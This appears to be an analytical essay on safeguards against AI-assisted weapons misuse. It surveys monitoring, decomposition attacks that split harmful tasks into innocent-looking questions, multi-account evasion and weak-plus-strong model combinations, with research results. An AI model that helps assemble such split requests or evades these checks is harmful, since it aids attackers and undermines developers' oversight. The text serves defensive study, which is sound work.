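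IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that American law does not generally require AI companies to report such queries, so the decision rests with them. It also reports that people had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If a company loosens refusals for that reason, it depends more on catching the few dangerous users.

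### The retreat from offline monitoring

Anthropic has moved the other way, towards blocking in real time. In May 2025, it said that offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterwards, could show which jailbreaks people were really using and how fast new ones appeared. It also expected offline monitors to be more accurate than its real-time guards, because they can take longer and use more computing power. In February 2026, Anthropic made offline monitoring a lower priority, and the only reason it gave was that it hadn't found the measure "actionable enough".

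The burden of false alarms and the difficulty of judging intent are both plausible explanations. In two of Anthropic's later cases, researchers were redesigning toxins or building tools to do so, with stated aims that were at least partly medical. A reviewer who read every message might still not have known whether to ban them. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't settle such cases either, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting people beforehand means a reviewer doesn't have to guess their purpose from a few suspicious queries.

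Companies that grant such access still have to watch how people use it. As of February, Anthropic had exempted a few hundred users from its classifier guards. That count excludes government customers with security clearance and users at one large life sciences company, which could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely, "though not implausible", to obtain or steal an exemption, partly because it monitors what trusted customers do.

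The retreat also wasn't general. OpenAI still counted offline detection among its defences against cyber misuse in September 2026. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This review took place after the fact and produced leads. Starting from a list of institutions instead of the whole stream of queries would have removed most of the false alarms, but it would miss a lone attacker with no institution behind them.

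Anthropic now argues that protecting this sort of research requires information about accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse afterwards. Some of that data doesn't exist, because the platform for life scientists hid its users' content by going through a service that retained none. Its users were still reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

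## Can a harmful project be split into questions that look harmless?

Refusals, classifier guards and monitors depend on a request containing some sign of harm. An attacker may be able to avoid any such sign through decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into questions that each look harmless and combining the answers. In the example of steps A to E, suppose the safeguards reliably block one question in step C. The attacker might get the same information from four narrower questions that students routinely ask. Unlike a jailbreak, decomposition never requires a response that the developer would want to block.

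### The same question from a student and an attacker

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask one of those four questions in the same words, and one of them is the attacker. A stateless safeguard judges each request alone, and these requests are identical, so it must refuse students as often as it refuses the attacker. To stop the attacker nine times in ten, it has to refuse about 9,000 legitimate requests. A more capable judge doesn't help, because it could at best estimate that one asker in 10,000 is dangerous, without being able to tell which one.

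Sun and colleagues describe when a harmful task can be split this way. The service refuses the task when someone requests it directly, and the attacker can't complete it without the service. But the attacker can divide it into several requests, none sufficient alone, that a safeguard that judges each request separately ought to allow. If a good judge could recognize the purpose from one of the requests, the task doesn't qualify, and a better classifier could catch it. It isn't publicly known how much of a weapons project would qualify. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, three guard models labelled about 97% of the separated parts benign, although the benchmark's designers had split the tasks to make the parts look benign.

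Three strangers who each want one piece of information can leave a service with exactly the same record as one attacker with three accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that no safeguard working only from that record can tell the two cases apart, because the attacker combines the answers where the service can't see.

### How the idea developed

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, described the problem in terms of pieces and structure. A forbidden text *w* can be written as

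*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where each *e* is a piece and *S* is the structure that joins them. Every piece can be permissible when the whole is not. If a user requests each piece in a separate conversation, a filter sees neither the other pieces nor the structure. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a similar loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots each perform an apparently innocent act and together poison someone. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting better classifiers to solve it.

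In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) asked how a tester could measure the danger. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any single response is forbidden. A refusal test measures protection only against security adversaries, so a model could pass it perfectly and still give an inferential adversary everything they need.

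*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extended the idea to several models. Jones and colleagues note that many malicious tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but malicious ones. An attacker can use a leading model for the hard parts and a weaker model that doesn't refuse for the malicious parts. Both developers may have tested their own models and correctly found them safe, one because the model refuses and the other because it isn't capable enough. A release decision can therefore become outdated when another company releases a new model.

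### A definition of leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues measure how far the model's responses move an attacker towards the answer to a forbidden question. Leakage is high if the attacker becomes much more confident in the correct answer and ends up fairly sure of it. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before consulting the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. When there is one correct answer,

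leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The logarithm captures the proportional gain in confidence, and multiplying by *p*₁ discounts gains that leave the attacker almost as ignorant as before. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The leakage is zero for someone who already knew the answer, however alarming the text looks, so the measure is closer to uplift than to a refusal rate.

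For a series of *k* questions, the definition averages leakage over all the sets of responses that the safeguards might release. A safety guarantee requires this average to stay below a limit, whichever questions the attackers under consideration ask. If the responses are suitably independent, limiting each one's leakage to ε limits the total to *k*ε. To keep the total for 30 questions below 1, a developer would therefore have to keep the leakage from each response below 1/30.

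Such a guarantee makes the model less useful to legitimate users. One safeguard that provides it returns the model's real response with a fixed probability and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing question would leak 1 unit, a leakage limit of 1/30 means that users get a real response to only one in 30 requests on average. More selective safeguards could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard with this guarantee restricts what legitimate users can learn. In this case it restricts biologists most, because they want to know much the same things as the attacker.

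The 2024 paper also tested decomposition on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a guard model had flagged as unsafe. With the same small model as the attacker, average leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for an established jailbreak method. Decomposition also triggered fewer flags per attack (0.34 compared with 1.15). But a multiple-choice question tells the attacker exactly what to find out and lists the possible answers, which is help that a person planning a weapons project doesn't get.

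### What the attacker has to know already

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only for someone who knows the structure *S* and which pieces to request. In their extreme case, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet supplies all the pieces of every forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text can put the letters in order. An attacker who requests more harmless pieces therefore has to supply more of the expertise.

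The main reason to doubt that decomposition helps a novice is that the novice has to choose the questions, judge the answers and assemble them, which are skills a novice lacks. If the novice never thinks of a necessary question, the effect is the same as if the model had refused every attempt to ask it. A novice with an independent 90% chance of thinking of each of 30 necessary questions will think of all 30 only about 4% of the time, even if the model refuses nothing.

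Splitting a project also creates more chances for mistakes. If the attacker has a 1% chance of misunderstanding or misusing each answer, the chance of using 30 answers correctly is 74%. Replacing each question with four harmless ones raises the number of answers to 120 and lowers that chance to 30%.

Research on novices gives this argument mixed support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a series of computer-based problems. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, so they could evidently get good answers from the models and use them.

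But the researchers had chosen the questions, so the novices didn't have to work out what to ask. The models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices had trouble questioning the models or judging their responses. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. That finding is weak evidence about Anthropic's stricter safeguards, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released with them.

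### A second model that supplies the plan

A novice may not need to know how the project is structured if another model can supply that information. Versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed already exist, and no company can see how they are used. Given the harmful goal, such a model can generate the questions to put to a more capable, protected model.

Jones and colleagues tested such combinations on software tasks. In one experiment, the models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, succeeded 2.0% of the time alone, and Claude 3 Opus never did. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time, as graded by a language model. A person had decided how to split the work between them. In another experiment, the weaker model devised the harmless tasks itself, and the best combination succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for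 the weaker model alone. An attacker therefore doesn't always have to know how to split the task.

Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, tested the same idea with current models. They selected cybersecurity tasks that a protected model could do but refused, and that a weaker model without refusals had failed alone. On one set of exercises, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B completed 8 of 14 such tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The smaller Gemma-4-12B completed only 2 of 21 with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 15 with Claude Opus 4.8.

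The weaker model thus has to be capable itself, but a good score when working alone doesn't guarantee that it can use help. On a harder set based on real software projects, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of 43 tasks without assistance. With GPT-5.5 available, Gemma-4-31B solved three of the nine eligible tasks it had failed, and Qwen3.6-27B solved none of its nine. Asking for the right piece and using it correctly seems to be a separate skill from solving tasks alone.

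The experiment is weaker evidence about the safeguards on commercial products. The refusals came from an extra policy that the researchers had added to the protected models. Without that policy, the same models had completed the selected tasks when asked directly, even with their developers' own safeguards in place, so an attacker would not have needed to split those tasks.

### Software and laboratory work

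The second model is a bigger threat in software, mainly because an attacker can test software immediately. If a piece is wrong, the program fails within seconds and the model in charge can send another query, so the plan doesn't have to be good the first time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which a group the company calls GTG-1002 gave Claude parts of its attacks as tasks that looked innocuous on their own.

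A laboratory mistake may take weeks to appear, and it may be unclear which answer caused it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could openly ask leading models for a plan, and most still failed. A novice who had to hide the purpose from the best model and get the plan from a weaker one would probably have done no better. More capable models could change this, especially if they become good at working out why an experiment failed.

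Russinovich and colleagues also tested biology, but they scored written answers instead of laboratory results. Gemma-4-31B answered questions about eight steps of a hypothetical attack, and another model marked the answers out of 100 against an expert's criteria. Gemma averaged 62.3 on its own and 75.3 with supporting software, which included instructions for splitting the task and information about the marking criteria. The average rose to 83.1 when Gemma also had access to a protected model.

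More than 60% of the improvement therefore came from the supporting software, and only 7.8 points came from the protected model. A novice wouldn't have an expert's marking criteria. As with the scores in Anthropic's planning trial, these scores also don't show whether anyone could carry out the plans. The 62.3 figure is perhaps more worrying, because the developer of a protected model can't control what a downloaded model already provides.

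In laboratory work, then, a novice's lack of knowledge still hinders them more than a second model can help. This doesn't apply to a trained biologist, who may understand the project's structure well enough to split the work unaided.

### Anthropic's judgement

In February 2026, Anthropic considered whether an attacker could gain significant uplift by asking about "seemingly benign topics". It judged this unlikely because it had designed its classifier guards to limit such tactics, but it gave no test results to support this. It also described its refusal lines as quite broad on the relevant topics.

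A guard that covers the whole subject around step C could work by blocking the four narrower questions as well as the original one, though it would also block the students who ask them. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it had not extended its guards to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon, because doing so could seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences.

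The Microsoft experiment by Russinovich and colleagues doesn't directly test Anthropic's claim, because the researchers used xAI's Grok-4.3 in the biology test after Claude Opus 4.8 consistently blocked direct requests about biological weapons. But GPT-5.5, which also filters biological requests, raised the average score as much as Grok, which has no comparably strict filter. So a filter that stops direct requests apparently doesn't always stop the useful parts. However, the equal averages may hide differences between the eight steps, and Anthropic's safeguards may be broader than OpenAI's.

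Anthropic's judgement is most convincing for a novice, who has to get past the safeguards and also know what to ask. It is much less so for a skilled group. Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which suggests that it came to share this concern.

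## Can a safeguard judge the whole sequence of questions?

A stateful safeguard evaluates each request together with earlier ones, so it can respond to a combination of questions that look harmless one at a time. Suppose again that an attacker splits a blocked question about step C into four that students routinely ask. If one person asks all four, the safeguard can block the fourth and still answer students who ask only one or two. This works only if the safeguard can identify which requests belong together. Otherwise, it may miss an attacker whose questions are split across four histories, or block a student whose history has been merged with those of three unrelated students.

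### Ways of keeping track

A safeguard can keep a running summary of each conversation. After each request, a model updates a short description of what the user has asked so far, and a judge reads this summary with the next request. The summary stays short however long the conversation gets, but the judge never sees details that the summary leaves out, and each new conversation starts with a blank summary.

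A buffer stores earlier requests themselves, usually for one account, so a safeguard can connect questions from separate conversations. To save space, a developer could keep only the most suspicious requests.

Retrieval and clustering can work across accounts because neither needs to know who sent each request. Both convert each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With retrieval, the safeguard finds the earlier requests whose vectors are closest to the new one's and judges them all together. With clustering, it continually groups similar requests and sends suspicious groups to a judge. Both may miss related requests because parts of one project may not resemble each other. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

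### One account

To test a stateful safeguard, researchers need tasks that a protected model refuses and that an attacker can't do without that model's help. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) found existing tests unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on hazardous knowledge, so an attacker would have had almost no refusals to get around. Other tests were so easy that weak models without safeguards could pass them.

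The researchers therefore had a model write 4,800 harder and more openly harmful questions. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models gave the same answer, narrowed those to the 1,227 that Claude refused, and then selected 50 biology questions that weaker models usually got wrong. They also produced a cybersecurity set. They treated an answer as correct if the strong models agreed on it, so some of the accepted answers may be wrong.

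They then attacked several protected models, allowing twelve calls per biology question. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when the attacker asked directly, used the best of four jailbreak methods, or used the better of two ways of splitting the question.

| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
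| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the narrower ones. A developer who improves refusals and jailbreak resistance may therefore leave decomposition as the attacker's best option. The questions were multiple-choice, though, so the attacker already knew what to find out.

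Classifiers that read one input at a time had much more trouble identifying the narrower questions than the jailbreaks, and splitting a task into more parts made each part look more benign. Brown and colleagues propose that the developer keep a buffer of each user's queries and responses and block the user once the evidence in it points to misuse. They consider such defences promising, but the buffer depends on each user keeping a stable account, and even then it may miss misuse that is visible only across many users. In one of their examples, people making fraudulent job applications used models for ordinary-looking tasks such as cover letters and interview answers, and the developer had to compare the activity of many users to see the scheme.

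### A stream of anonymous requests

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) assumes that the developer has no reliable information about accounts. Its safeguard, also called TwinGate, receives one mixed stream of requests and must find related ones from the text alone.

TwinGate uses two encoders, small models that turn text into vectors. One represents the surface meaning of a request. The other is trained to give similar vectors to parts of the same harmful project, even when the parts concern different subjects, and to keep the vectors of harmless requests far away. When a request arrives, TwinGate first checks whether it nearly repeats an earlier one in surface meaning. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, which prevents a popular harmless question from looking like a coordinated attack. Otherwise, it compares the request with earlier ones by purpose and blocks it if any of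 them is close enough. It then stores the request for later comparisons.

The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including parts of 8,681 harmful projects and 250,625 harmless ones. On projects it had not seen in training, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful ones while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, it first blocked the attacker at the 2.65th request on average, after the attacker had received about 1.65 answers. When the researchers made TwinGate wait for three matching earlier requests instead of one, the share of harmful projects it caught fell from 77% to 51%.

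A project counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one of its requests. Because the traffic is anonymous, the developer has no account to ban, so the attacker loses one answer and can try again. The researchers report that attackers who adapted succeeded 18% of the time in their tests.

They also argue that evasion becomes harder as a project gets longer, because each new question has to avoid resembling all the earlier ones. If every earlier question independently rules out a share γ of the possible wordings, the expected number of tries for question *i* grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(*i* − 1). For the thirtieth question, that factor is about 21 if γ is 10% and about 537 million if γ is 50%. The safeguard could therefore be a minor inconvenience or a nearly complete defence, depending on γ, which a developer would have to measure for weapons questions.

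### Retrieval followed by a judge

TwinGate blocks a request because it is close to another one, without assessing what the two would accomplish together. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added that step in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, published in August. They trained a small encoder to retrieve earlier questions that serve the same goal, then gave a guard model the new question and the five closest earlier ones. The guard had to infer the likely underlying task and decide whether it was harmful.

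The researchers tested the method on 2,005 reworded questions from 334 projects, half of them harmful. They tried four guards with the same encoder.

| Guard | Benign questions blocked (of 903) | Harmful questions missed (of 1,102) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 130 (14.4%) | 309 (28.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 78 (8.6%) | 285 (25.9%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 32 (3.5%) | 457 (41.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 (9.0%) | 259 (23.5%) |

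The largest guard, Qwen3-14B, blocked the fewest benign questions but missed the most harmful ones. Better retrieval would not have solved this, because Qwen3-14B still missed about 38% of the harmful questions when the researchers replaced the retrieved questions with five that actually came from the same project. The other guards missed between 22% and 27%.

These rates apply to single questions, and a project in the test had six on average. If the misses were independent, an attacker would get all six questions past Qwen3-14B only about 0.5% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because the guard is given much the same set of questions each time, and a set that passes once is likely to pass again. If false blocks were independent, the 3.5% false-block rate would mean that about 19% of legitimate six-question projects had at least one question blocked.

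The test was easier than real use because the stored collection already contained every question from the same project, so the guard could judge the first question using ones that an attacker would not yet have asked. A safeguard running in real time would have less information early in a project, when a block would prevent the most harm.

Similar projects reduce retrieval accuracy more than a large volume of unrelated traffic does. When the researchers mixed the test questions with 50,000 real user queries, the encoder's closest match came from the right project 95.7% of the time. After they added the five questions from other projects that were most similar to each test question, the figure fell to 77.2%. In the hardest condition, the five encoders tested found the right project for 51% to 62% of harmful questions, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones.

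A stateful safeguard also needs an accurate record of what the attacker has already learned. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the narrower questions and partly refused another 19.2%. In the partial refusals, it added warnings or withheld something but still gave some useful information. A safeguard that recorded these as blocks would underestimate how much of the project was complete.

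The researchers present their method as a way to monitor requests and choose which to examine. They do not consider it ready to deploy as a complete defence. The developer would have to store and search sensitive conversations, and its record would have gaps if an attacker used several providers.

### The best possible safeguard

A better encoder or judge might improve all these results. Bowen Sun and colleagues asked in August 2026 how much improvement is possible when an attacker can use accounts that the developer can't link. Sun is also the lead author of TwinGate.

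They imagine an ideal defender with unlimited computing power and the complete record of requests. It knows exactly what each request would provide and every link between accounts that the service can detect. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers after they leave the service. No real safeguard working from the same record can do better than this defender.

To measure the problem, the researchers started with 500 synthetic cyber tasks and ran all the code in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks for development. Of the other 491, 262 met their conditions for a task that an attacker can split, and the separate answers combined into a working result. The main set contains the 91 tasks for which they had enough comparable benign requests.

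The 91 tasks require 365 pieces of functionality. The researchers collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, with at least ten for each, and ran tests to confirm that the answers provided them. They repeatedly changed which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker while leaving the text and order unchanged, so a safeguard couldn't succeed by recognising an attacker's writing style.

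A defender that cannot tell requests apart has to block them at the same rate, as with the students' questions about step C. If ten legitimate users request the same piece as the attacker, the defender will block, on average, ten benign requests for every attack request.

Because the attacker needs every piece of a task, the defender can save benign requests by blocking only the piece that the fewest other people want. Let *D* be the number of benign requests for that least-wanted piece, added up over all the tasks, and let *B* be the number of benign requests that the defender is willing to block on average. With one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that any defender can achieve is

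attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

This is the success rate on whichever task goes best for the attacker. Suppose there are two tasks, and the pieces that benign users request least have four matching benign requests in one task and six in the other. *D* is then ten. A defender that can tolerate ten false blocks can stop both tasks. If it can tolerate only five on average, it can toss a coin at the start and block both pieces for everyone if it lands heads. Attack success is then 50%, and the researchers prove that no policy can do better. The proof assumes that no two tasks share a piece. When tasks do share pieces, a single block can disrupt several of them, so stopping them takes somewhat fewer false blocks.

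If every piece had one matching benign request, *D* would be 91, and stopping every task would mean blocking 91 of the 365 benign requests, or about 25%. With the 11,393 benign requests that the researchers collected, *D* is 1,998, so stopping every task means blocking 17.5% of them. The share is lower because some pieces match fewer benign requests than others, and the defender can choose a piece with few matches in each task. Stopping a quarter of the tasks means blocking only 2.2%, because the defender can start with the tasks that require blocking the fewest benign requests. But a defender that had to protect all the tasks equally and could block only 1% of the matching benign requests would reduce attack success only to 94%.

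These percentages count only people who want the same pieces as the attacker. In one simulated mix of traffic, requests for those pieces made up 0.061% of benign use. A safeguard that stopped every attack in that mix would block about a quarter of them, but only 0.016% of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over all traffic can understate the burden a safeguard imposes. A developer could still decide that the safeguard is worth this burden, but averaging doesn't reduce the burden on the affected users.

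### Why retries remove the advantage

The ideal defender does much better if legitimate users are recognisable. If most benign requests for a piece come from established customers and the attacker uses a new account, the defender can block newcomers and let known customers through. In the most favourable arrangement tested, this stopped every one-attempt attack and blocked only 0.8% of the matching benign requests. When every legitimate user also appeared as a newcomer, the share of benign requests blocked was again 17.5%.

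Retries remove most of this advantage. One block only delays an attacker who can ask again, so the defender has to keep blocking until the attacker gives up. Legitimate newcomers also retry, and the defender can't tell them from the attacker, so it has to block their retries too. Each newcomer it shuts out therefore uses up several false blocks from the budget instead of one.

Let *R* be the number of attempts that each person makes before giving up, β the share of benign requests that the defender may block, and *d* the share of legitimate users it must shut out to stop every task. The lowest achievable success rate becomes

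attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)β))).

For a small budget β, the reduction in attack success is roughly β/(*dR*), so doubling the number of attempts halves the reduction. In the most favourable arrangement, a budget of 1% stops every attack when people make one attempt. Attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

Part of this increase comes from counting blocked requests instead of people. If the developer counts a legitimate user as harmed only when every attempt fails, the trade-off between attack success and users harmed is the same for any number of attempts. For a given rate of attack success, the developer must still shut out the same share of legitimate users, but it now has to block every attempt they make instead of just one.

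An attacker who retries also learns from each response whether that sort of request gets through, but the developer can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a student. In simulations, attackers who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked their requests had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for attackers who never changed their approach. The service could stop them by always withholding one necessary piece of the workflow, but then people with a legitimate use for that piece couldn't get it either.

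### Ten policies and a limited budget

The researchers then tested ten policies: no safeguard, eight working safeguards, and one policy given perfect information about which piece each request provides. A policy stayed within budget if it blocked at most 1% of matching benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy both stopped attacks and stayed within budget.

The table shows some of the results for one attempt at each piece. The researchers set the thresholds on one group of tasks, then tested the policies on similar and unfamiliar tasks. The last row is a reference case outside the ten, in which the safeguard can see who combines the answers.

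| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matching benign requests blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Matching benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering and a judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary and a judge | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
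| Perfect record of pieces, pooled across users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Safeguard that sees who combines answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The running summary blocked nearly two-thirds of the legitimate requests on the unfamiliar tasks, which undercuts its otherwise excellent results there. Across 1,381 combinations of policy and threshold, the median policy blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as matching benign ones. The safeguards reduced attack success mostly by blocking everyone who asked for part of the workflow, including legitimate users.

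The results for the working safeguards are weak evidence about what a large developer could build. The four that used a language model as judge relied on a small one, with 2 billion parameters, and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the benign requests began with background text longer than that, so those excerpts left out the actual question. The version of TwinGate in the table processed less than 5% of a typical request. Even after the researchers corrected this in a separate check, TwinGate had no setting that stayed within budget and blocked anything.

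The perfect record of pieces is better evidence because it makes no mistakes about what a request provides. It stopped every attack when it pooled requests across all users, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the matching benign requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no benign requests, but every attack from new accounts succeeded. A better classifier would not have fixed either problem. Only the safeguard that could identify who combined the answers did well at both stopping attacks and allowing benign requests.

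Some working safeguards succeeded against a single attempt. In one set of trials on the similar tasks, the policy that matched requests to known pieces stayed within budget and reduced attack success to zero, but after one retry the average rose to 98.9%. On the unfamiliar tasks, when many legitimate users wanted the same pieces, every policy within budget let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

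The running summary worked better when few other people requested the same pieces. With one benign request for each attack request, it limited attack success to 40% with one attempt and 84% with five. A stateful safeguard is therefore most useful for pieces that people rarely request for legitimate reasons.

### Software tasks and weapons projects

All 91 tasks in the study are software tasks, and an attack counts as successful once the attacker has received every piece. But in a laboratory project, an attacker could have every answer and still fail.

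The benign requests are constructed, about 98% of them by a single model pipeline. There are no public data on how many legitimate users want the same pieces as a real attacker, or how often those users ask from new accounts. Both quantities determine how much stopping attacks would burden legitimate users, so neither the 17.5% nor the 0.8% is an estimate for weapons questions. The burden could be much lower for a piece that only a few laboratories need, and much higher for one commonly taught to undergraduates.

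The mathematical result also assumes that nothing in the developer's records distinguishes the attacker from legitimate users. A careful, well-funded group with many separate identities comes closest to meeting this assumption. A lone amateur is more likely to use one account, pay with the same card, or ask all the questions in one evening, any of which would help the developer connect the requests. The study is therefore a stronger argument against relying on stateful safeguards to stop skilled groups than novices.

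### What would help

Sun and colleagues conclude that a stateful safeguard needs either information that the requests don't contain or some limit on what attackers can do. More analysis of the same conversations would not be enough, because even the model's answers and internal activity don't show who combines the answers elsewhere.

Reliably identifying users helps most directly. If the developer can link all of an attacker's accounts, the four questions about step C appear in one history, where a safeguard can find them using a buffer or summary. The researchers also mention reputation, payment records, and privacy-preserving credentials, which could let a service recognise a returning user without learning who they are.

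A cost for new accounts limits how many histories an attacker can spread a project across, and a limit on attempts reduces *R*. Changes in *R* matter most when *R* is small. In the most favourable arrangement, going from one attempt to two raised attack success from 0% to 37%, so allowing even a few free retries could remove much of the safeguard's benefit.

Scoped authorisation means that the developer provides a sensitive capability only to users it has approved for that purpose. A strict rule for everyone else then blocks fewer legitimate requests, because approved users are exempt from it. If approved users made 90% of the legitimate requests for every piece, stopping all 91 tasks would block about 1.8% of the matching benign requests instead of 17.5%.

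Developers can also control how people use the model's outputs. A service could run code in a restricted environment and return only the result, so that the user never gets the code to combine with other pieces. This suits software better than weapons questions, where the answer is usually information the user can copy. All these measures make access harder for legitimate users or reduce their privacy, and determined attackers will try to get around them.

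## Must a safeguard stop every step or only the critical ones?

Each blocked step inconveniences some legitimate users, so a developer wants to block as few as possible. Blocking one step is enough if every route to the weapon passes through it and the block holds. If attackers can get around that step, the developer has to block a combination of steps that closes every route.

### Routes and cuts

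In the example of steps A to E, the attacker needed all five. Suppose instead that everyone has to start with A, but can then finish either by doing B and C or by doing D and E. Each step requires one answer from the model. In words, the project needs

A and [(B and C) or (D and E)].

Suppose a workflow has two alternative routes, one requiring steps A, B, and C and the other requiring A, D, and E. A cut is a set of steps that includes at least one from every route. A is a cut by itself because both routes require it. B and D together are also a cut, but B and C are not, because they leave the route through D and E open.

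Let P(A) be the chance that the attacker gets the answer for step A, and so on for the other steps. If these chances are independent and the attacker can try both routes,

completion rate = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B) × P(C)) × (1 − P(D) × P(E))].

If the attacker has five attempts at each step, the retry formula gives a 4.9% chance of getting past a 99% block and a 96.9% chance of getting past a 50% block.

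If the developer blocks 99% of attempts at A and nothing else, the completion rate is about 5%. If it blocks 50% of attempts at every step, the completion rate is about 97%, or 91% for an attacker who has to commit to one route. One strong block on a true bottleneck is therefore far better than five weak ones. Adding the weak blocks to the strong one would reduce the completion rate only from 4.90% to 4.88%.

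If the answer to A is in a textbook, the strong block on A no longer stops anyone, and the developer has to block a step on each of the two remaining branches. The developer can do this by blocking B and D, B and E, C and D, or C and E.

Blocking some of these pairs may affect legitimate users much more than blocking others. Suppose legitimate users make 1,000 requests a month about A, 40 about B, 600 about C, 60 about D and 800 about E. The table shows what happens when the developer blocks 99% of all requests about the chosen steps.

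| Steps blocked | Legitimate requests affected | Completion rate | Completion rate if A is in a textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | 100% |
| B and C | 640 | 100% | 100% |
| B and D | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| A, B and D | 1,100 | 0.5% | 10% |
| All five | 2,500 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Blocking B and C affects 640 legitimate requests and stops no attackers, while blocking B and D affects only 100 and stops nine attackers in ten, wherever they get the answer to A. The number of steps a safeguard covers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

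The ideal defender in the study by Bowen Sun and colleagues limited disruption to other people by blocking the piece of each task that the fewest of them wanted. This works when a task has only one route. When there are several, the defender has to find the set of blocks that closes every route with the least disruption, and routes that share no steps require at least one block each.

### When one block is enough

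A developer can rely on blocking a single step only if every route to the weapon requires that step, attackers can't get the answer elsewhere, the safeguard recognises the request, and the block holds up against repeated attempts.

A step can be difficult without being unavoidable. Anthropic relied on biosecurity experts for its view that weapons projects often have a bottleneck. But a step where many projects fail may be necessary only on the route that most people try. Someone with better advice, perhaps from the model itself, might choose a route that avoids it.

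Blocking an answer on one company's model can stop attackers only if they can't get it from any other source they have now, including rival models and models they can download. Anthropic uses an earlier baseline, counting only the harm that AI adds compared with a world in which attackers had the sorts of tools available in 2023. That baseline is sensible for judging how much danger advanced AI has created, but an answer that nobody could have found in 2023 might be freely available today. Blocking it would then inconvenience researchers without stopping an attacker.

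Recognition fails if an attacker can replace the blocked question with several that students routinely ask, as in the earlier example of step C. It also fails if the attacker never asks the model about a step. This could happen even at a step that every project must pass, if that step is mainly manual work.

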